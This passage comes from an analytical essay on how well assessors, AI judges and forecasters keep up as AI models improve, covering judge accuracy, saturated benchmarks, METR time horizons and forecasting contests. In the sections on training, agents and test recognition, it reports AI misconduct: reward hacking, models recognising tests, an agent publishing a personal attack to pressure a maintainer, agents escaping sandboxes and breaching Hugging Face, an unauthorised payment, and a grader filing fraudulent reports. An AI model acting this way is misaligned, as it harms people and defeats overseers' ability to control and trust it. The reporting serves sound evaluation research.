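| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
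| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

FutureProof was negative for all nine weak-trained judges, with drops of 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Mistral-24B with the combined recipe was the most accurate judge on weak answers, but it also had the largest drop, from 71.4% to 65.2%, raising its error rate by about a fifth. Mistral-24B belongs to the strong group, so being as capable as the models it was grading didn't prevent the drop.

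Retraining on strong answers helped all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text credits the largest gain to Mistral-24B, but the raw accuracies show that it was Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.)

Each accuracy is based on about 2,500 pairs, so chance could make two of them differ by nearly three points. The smallest drops are therefore weak evidence individually. The fact that all nine judges got worse is stronger evidence, though they share base models and test problems and so aren't independent.

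The effect was smaller on a second dataset, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, from law to the sciences. Singh and colleagues report results there for six weak-trained judges, which lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points, all within the range of chance. Retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that the loss is smaller where questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. If so, a rate of decay measured in mathematics would not apply to an assessor's record in biology.

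The stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder to spot. The three base models, which had not been trained to judge either group, also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the judges' familiarity with the weak models' style is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the drop. Training on strong answers could make up for this difficulty. On average, strong-trained judges got 55.0% of strong pairs right, about the same as the 54.5% that weak-trained judges got on weak pairs.

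The judges could catch up because the problems had answer keys to learn from. Someone judging whether a model's plan for a safety experiment is sound usually has no such key, and nobody can yet check the answers that most need checking.

### Why accuracy carries down better than up

Strong-trained judges did nearly as well on weak answers as the judges trained on them, averaging 53.4% against 54.5%. Using the mismatched judge therefore lowered the average by about one point, compared with four points when weak-trained judges graded strong answers. This is probably in part because a judge that can find subtle mistakes can usually find crude ones too. That doesn't fully explain the results, because eight of the nine strong-trained judges still did somewhat worse on weak answers than on strong ones.

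This asymmetry makes track records less useful, because assessors nearly always build them on weaker models and use them to support judgments about stronger ones. A record would be better support for judgments about a less capable version of a model that the assessor had already judged accurately.

Singh and colleagues also tried updating judges instead of training new ones. They gave the three DPO judges trained on weak answers a shorter round of training on strong answers. The gap between weak and strong answers narrowed for all three, which they describe as a consistent improvement. But accuracy on strong answers rose only from 33.9% to 37.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral-24B, and it stayed at about 55% for Ministral-8B. All three remained more than three points below judges trained on strong answers from the start. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, the gap narrowed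 mostly because the judges got worse on weak answers.

A small gap between an assessor's accuracy on old and new cases therefore doesn't by itself show that the assessor has kept up. The assessor may have become equally mediocre at both, which can be seen only by looking at the two accuracies separately.

New questions can lower a judge's accuracy even more than new models do. The strong-trained Mistral-24B judge with the combined recipe scored 81.3% on fresh answers to problems from its own training set, but only 71.1% on unfamiliar problems. The weak-trained version scored 76.9% on weak answers to familiar problems and 65.2% on strong answers to unfamiliar ones. An evaluation team that measured this version in the first setting and used it in the second would overestimate its accuracy by nearly 12 points. New models usually get harder questions, so both changes tend to happen together.

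A judge may also have trouble with work it couldn't have done itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large model tried to repair flawed responses, with and without feedback from a user. The same model then judged a smaller model's responses to the same requests. Although it was more capable than the model it was judging, it was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on requests where it had needed the feedback to repair the response.

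The models in these experiments only had to answer questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test closer to safety work, in which one model worked on an assigned task while secretly pursuing a hidden one, and a second model reviewed its actions. The reviewer's rate of catching the hidden task depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that keeps the same monitor while its agents improve should therefore not expect the monitor's detection rate to stay the same.

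### Human experts grading stronger models

These results apply only partly to human experts. An expert can run the code, look up a reference or spend a day on a suspicious step, whereas the AI judges read each pair and gave a verdict. But the judges trained on up to 70,000 pairs with known answers, far more feedback than any human assessor gets. A human version of the experiment would have the same experts grade weak and strong models' answers to the same problems, all with known solutions. Each existing study covers part of this design.

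The closest study is *GDPval* (2025), which asked experts to compare models' work with professionals' work on real tasks from the experts' own occupations. Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an expert agreed with an automated grader 65.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, because their work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

Lower agreement doesn't prove that the experts made more mistakes. When two pieces of work are almost equally good, there may be no right answer about which is better, and reasonable people will differ. But disagreement affects a track record in much the same way as mistakes do, because the verdict on a strong model depends more on which expert graded it, and experts who agreed about every earlier model may disagree about this one.

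People can also be worse than AI judges at finding errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) compared models with one medical expert at judging answers to medical questions. Some of the answers contained deliberate errors. Almost all the models did better than the expert at recognising correct answers and at describing what was wrong with the others. A panel might have done better than a single expert, though, since several clinicians together had produced the reference answers.

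People probably make errors partly because they respond to how an answer reads. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to trust fluent, well-organised answers. They filled in gaps for the model, treated speculation as reasonable elaboration and struggled to notice contradictions. They also skimmed for keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

If clumsy writing and wrong answers went together in earlier models, evaluators who were swayed by fluency would often have been right. They would lose that advantage once a model wrote equally well whether or not it was correct. The study didn't compare weaker with stronger models, so this is a guess about what happens between generations.

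Experts can still find fault with the best current models' work in their own fields. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's jobs. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

This is good evidence that stronger models haven't surpassed human graders' ability to judge them. The Epoch staff knew the work well and had a standard to compare it with, which few outside assessors of a frontier model have. But the faults they found don't show how many others they missed. Measuring that would require giving graders work with known errors, as in the medical test.

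### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Tests with automatic scoring avoid the problem of fallible graders, but each test can only compare models within a limited range of ability. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and excellent models both score 100%. Models now pass quickly through the range in between.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and 86.4% by 2023. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further, and the remaining differences between models could be noise.

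METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model's successes set a lower limit on the horizon, and its failures on longer tasks set an upper limit. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures left to estimate the upper limit from.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark with far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the benchmark's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

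With so few long tasks, adding or removing a single one might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee. METR runs each task six times, but repetition doesn't help much because a model often solves a given task every time or never. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

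The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At the pace METR had measured since 2023, with horizons doubling every 131 days, models would take about 16 months to improve that much. The bottom is almost exactly METR's 320-minute estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Nobody doubts that Opus 4.6 is better, since it solved harder tasks. But the interval is so wide that it barely separates a prediction of no change from a prediction of a doubling, or even a tenfold increase.

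A prediction can be scored against a measured time horizon only if the measurement is more precise than the prediction. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts are hardest to score for the most capable models, where they matter most.

The gap is particularly serious for judgments that a model cannot do something dangerous, because these require an upper limit on its ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* connects this problem to Anthropic's use of a staff survey to decide whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher. When tests can no longer rule out an ability, experts have to use their own judgment, which is a different task for an assessor whose record consists of reading clear test results.

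### Making the test harder changes the measure

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. When METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Going much further is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it.

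New tasks also change the results for old models. METR's January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and cut the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 by 57%. A prediction of 140 minutes for GPT-5 would have looked almost perfect on the old tasks but too low by a factor of 1.5 on the new ones. Anyone keeping a record of predictions has to note which version of the test each one referred to, and ideally rescore old predictions on the new tasks.

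The scale's steps are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A correct prediction of the earlier jump is weak evidence that the assessor can predict the later one.

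METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual measurements behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's human completion times enter the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons changed much more. Accounting for people who failed a task raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. These results are reassuring for studying the pace of progress, but less so for deciding whether to release a particular model.

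In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

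The main thing still unmeasured is how far progress on tasks a computer can check carries over to work where success is slow or hard to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Teamwork was an earlier gap. In January, METR (2026) noted that all its tasks were self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve collaboration. None of its tasks had a model go back and forth with a person, so there was no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project.

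Open-ended tasks extend the range of the test by using human graders, but the graders' accuracy is then in question again. METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models designed, which may have been easy. If later designs come close to the staff's own, graders will probably disagree more, as the experts in *GDPval* did, and agreement among them won't show who is right. METR could check its staff's judgment by building a few of the rejected designs and seeing whether any work.

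## New training methods, new settings and models that recognise tests

An assessor's accuracy on earlier models may not predict their accuracy on a new one, even when the new model's work is no harder to check. The developer may have trained the model in a way that changes what its behaviour indicates, or given it tools that let it fail in ways earlier models couldn't. The model may also recognise when it is being tested, in which case its results show only how it behaves in tests.

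### What training on checkable tasks changed

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Assessors could usually judge whether a model was able to do a task by whether it answered correctly. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

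The scoring program usually checks the result, not how the model got it. The model may find a shortcut that satisfies the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then rewards the shortcut and makes it more common. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that a scoring program that doesn't detect the cheating "pays out anyway". A high score may then show only that the model can satisfy the program.

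Training can also change the cues that assessors look for in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The test scenarios tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log. The share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tests.

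The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, where the model reasons about how someone outside the scenario's story might be grading or overseeing it. Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capability. In the log scenario, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't simply due to the model writing more. Later training runs at OpenAI showed a similar increase.

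The model's vocabulary also changed during training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare early on but later became more common and more often referred to something outside the story. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this. An assessor who had learned from earlier models to search for words like "test" would have missed some of the relevant reasoning.

The reasoning also did not reliably predict behaviour. Metagaming increased during this training, but the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. Between the end of this stage and o3's release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a quiz where the model learned that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

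The improvement in the log scenario may mean that the model learned to act well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Their study shows that a cue can change its meaning during a single model's training, but it doesn't show that any assessor misjudged o3 because of these changes.

### From chat to agents

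A person usually decides what to do with a chat model's text, but an agent can act on its own output directly. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives models tools and broad permissions. After a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code. A chat model could have written the same attack, but somebody else would have had to publish it. A long record of harmless chat therefore includes few occasions when this failure was possible.

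More persistent agents can also show that an earlier judgment was right for the wrong reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one test it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public GitHub page, although it had been told to post them only to Slack. Anyone who had judged that OpenAI's models would stay inside the sandbox was right about the earlier models, but partly because those models gave up when they reached its limits.

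OpenAI says its pre-deployment evaluations missed these failures. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on known failures, but weaker evidence that they will work on new failures that arise because the next model is more persistent.

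In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get past it. Many of the agents were looking for solutions to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

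The same report describes a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on such tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. A judgment based on ChatGPT's behaviour could therefore be accurate for customers but badly wrong for the same model in an internal test with fewer safeguards.

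Some of this was foreseeable. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these observations were. That was partly a failure to pass on a warning, which better prediction would not have fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, sets out the company's judgments before it released the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI treated all three as having High capability, a category in its safety framework, in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It judged that none of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks. Within days, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, took part in the Hugging Face incident, though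 an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

The incident fits the system card's High rating for cybersecurity, but it hardly tests the card's judgment about safeguards because the production safeguards weren't running. Anyone tracking OpenAI's accuracy should therefore score the two judgments separately.

Another incident shows how late the evidence can arrive. On June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, Forlini reports. The payment came 13 days before the system card was published, but OpenAI discovered it only in September. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most dated from May or June but were discovered or disclosed months later. OpenAI's judgments would therefore have scored better in July than in October under the same rules.

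Some cases resembled problems OpenAI already knew about. According to SiliconANGLE, the company regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as another instance of a type of misalignment it had described in its GPT-5.6 safety notes. A developer can know that a kind of failure exists without being able to predict when it will happen or how much harm it will do.

AI judges also have new ways to fail when they act as agents. In one case Forlini describes, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour, marking some responses correct and others incorrect. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. A grader's record of agreeing with human experts about written answers gives little information about this risk.

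Published records of incidents are too incomplete to show how much worse newer models are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and one from the card for Opus 4.6. METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, and the counts don't allow for how much each model was used.

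### A finding that went out of date

The spread of agents also overtook one of the most careful measurements of how useful AI is to programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

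The developers wrongly expected to save time, and the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom the researchers asked made the same mistake. The table also shows METR's later estimates, with 95% confidence intervals where it reported them.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
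| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, ten of the original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

A forecast of no effect would have missed the 2025 result by 19 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers and nearly 60 for the experts. Yet the developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They misjudged how the tools affected the total time, and using the tools for weeks hardly changed their minds.

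Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not rule out future models speeding up developers, even in the same setting. In February 2026, METR published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which the ten returning developers seemed to be faster with AI. Both confidence intervals from the second experiment include zero effect, but the one for the returning developers barely overlaps with the interval from early 2025. METR thinks it likely that the newer tools speed developers up more than the old ones did, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

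AI tools had become so popular that the experiment no longer worked well. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both problems probably made the measured speed-up smaller than the real one. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers now worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

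Asking people directly is easier but may be no more accurate. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first estimate is for a period when the experiment found a slowdown, although the respondents were different people and estimated value rather than speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they had its earlier findings in mind.

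The machine-learning experts' forecast of a 38% saving was badly wrong in early 2025, but by late 2025 it was at the edge of the range consistent with the data for the returning developers. A sceptic who predicted a slowdown would have been right the first time and probably wrong the second. Because the accuracy of an unchanged forecast can shift this way, a forecast about AI's effects should include a date and the tools it refers to.

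### When models recognise tests

In the productivity experiment, people's behaviour undermined the measurement. Models can also undermine a measurement by recognising that they are in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test.

By this measure, awareness has often been high but hasn't risen steadily. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported an increase from 20% to 80% over the model's training, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14% of samples. Forkast reported that the figure in Apollo's later tests was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios varied, so these rates can't be read as a single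 trend across companies.

The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them but said so in writing less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that rates of written awareness may be unreliable for this reason. According to a system card passage in a LessWrong thread by Ivanov, Anthropic instead estimated awareness from a model's internal activity in one test involving blackmail, and found very high rates of awareness that the model had not put into words.

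Li and colleagues avoided relying on what models volunteer by asking them directly. They showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best:

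- Anthropic's models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89.
- OpenAI's scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83.
- Google's scored 0.76 and 0.87.

Some of these differences are small. The choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08, which is why the researchers chose the best questions for each model separately. Anthropic's lowest score came from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the top-scoring Opus 4.6, so the gap reflects size as well as age. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Still, the results do not support the hope that newer models are recognising fewer tests.

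Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's written awareness of being tested, which in some cases made misaligned actions more likely. The paper found very little written awareness in its own tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews other experiments that found small effects, or effects that differed in direction between models.

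Apollo Research changed its reading of the GPT-5 results for a related reason. GPT-5 deceived less often where it showed more awareness of being tested, but this was because some scenarios produced both more awareness and less deception. Within a single scenario, the two were not consistently linked. Apollo therefore no longer considered the correlation clear evidence that awareness made the model more honest, but it still couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than in use.

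If models can recognise tests, assessors' past accuracy becomes a weaker guide to their next judgment than if faults were only harder to detect. For example, if one model in ten is harmful, and a test passes 95% of harmless models and 20% of harmful ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If subtler faults double the share of harmful models that pass, to 40%, that chance rises to between 4% and 5%. If harmful models instead recognise the test 80% of the time and always behave well when they do, but otherwise still pass 20% of the time, they pass 84% of the time overall. A model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being harmful, close to the 10% chance before the test.

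More testing helps when harmful models are hard to detect for reasons other than recognising the test. If the two tests' errors are independent, adding the second would cut the share of harmful models that pass from 40% to 16%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one. If each model recognises either both tests or neither, the second test cuts the share only from 84% to 81%.

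When a question is merely hard, there also tend to be signs of it, such as experts disagreeing about the answer. But when a model recognises a test and behaves well, the experts can all agree on what they saw and still be wrong about what the model will do elsewhere. Old judgments can have the same problem, because an earlier model may have passed by recognising the test without writing that it had. The assessor's record would look just as good, though some of its successes didn't really test the assessor's judgment.

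Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, but it can also mislead. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has recognised a simulation and inferred that its actions have no consequences. METR says that models typically know when they are in a test and behave better in one. It is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible. It may also explore how companies could investigate worrying behaviour in real use, where a model's actions have consequences even if it thinks it is in a test.

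## How forecasters of AI progress have fared since 2021

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores or dates have longer track records than people who judge whether a model is safe. Their questions often have a published answer within a year or two, and scoring their forecasts doesn't require knowing how a model would behave outside a test. Several forecasters have also made new predictions since their first ones came due, so readers can compare their earlier and later accuracy.

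### A benchmark contest in two rounds

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

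The forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

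Timing also mattered a great deal. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Steinhardt published personal forecasts for this second round in July 2022. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), that result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th, both near the middle. This was a big improvement on 2021, when Steinhardt had thought even Hypermind's MATH forecasts were aggressive. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt.

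This time the MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt also checked whether the personal forecasts were right for the right reasons. The reasoning published with them included most of the improvements that later raised the MATH score, but did not account for larger models also training on more data. Steinhardt points out that two good forecasts are a very short record. Still, the published reasoning makes them more informative than the numbers alone.

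### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants included experts in these fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them.

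Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three language benchmarks and at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
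| Gold-level olympiad result in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at overall scores would not have known that superforecasters were particularly weak on AI.

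Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two naive baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, though, "no change" would have failed badly.

Participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

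### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers wanted to use short-run accuracy to decide whose estimates of long-run risk deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So in this group, neither people who think the risk from AI is exaggerated nor people who think it is underrated can claim the better forecasters' support.

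This doesn't show that accuracy on short-run questions fails to carry over to long-run ones. Nobody knows yet whose long-run estimates are right, so the organisers could compare short-run accuracy only with the estimates themselves. Suppose the true risk is 5%, the accurate forecasters all say 5%, and half of the inaccurate ones say 1% while the other half say 9%. The forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions are then also right about the long-run risk, but the correlation between accuracy and the risk estimates is zero. To see the pattern, one would have to compare how widely the estimates vary within each group.

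Noise could also hide a real relationship. In a group of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also an imperfect measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in skill, the organisers would expect a true correlation of 0.3 to appear as 0.15, because it is multiplied by the square root of a quarter. They could easily miss a correlation that small.

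More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will at least show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. That is a more direct test of whether accuracy carries over than a correlation between accuracy and beliefs about 2100.

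### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra had a strong record before making predictions for 2026. Cotra came third among 421 people in AI Digest's survey forecasting AI progress during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February and could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible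 that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

The first forecast depended heavily on the choice of trend. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That pace gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026, starting from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Cotra had noticed signs of faster recent growth and raised the forecast to 24 hours. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which gives about 45 hours.

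"The trend continues" can therefore produce different naive baselines, depending on when the forecaster decides the trend began. Even with the start date fixed, the uncertainty is large. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's later estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158. Over the same 13 months, a doubling time of 104 days leads to a time horizon of about 78 hours, and one of 158 days leads to about 31 hours.

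Measurements from November suggest that Cotra's January forecast was too low but not absurd. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Cotra's median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result was at the 80th percentile of the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results at or above that percentile one time in five.

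By the same measurement, the revised guess of more than 100 hours would be too high by a factor of at least 2.5, so the revision may have overcorrected. Neither forecast has a final score yet, because the year isn't over, developers have released newer models, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a different mix of tasks from the one Cotra had in mind.

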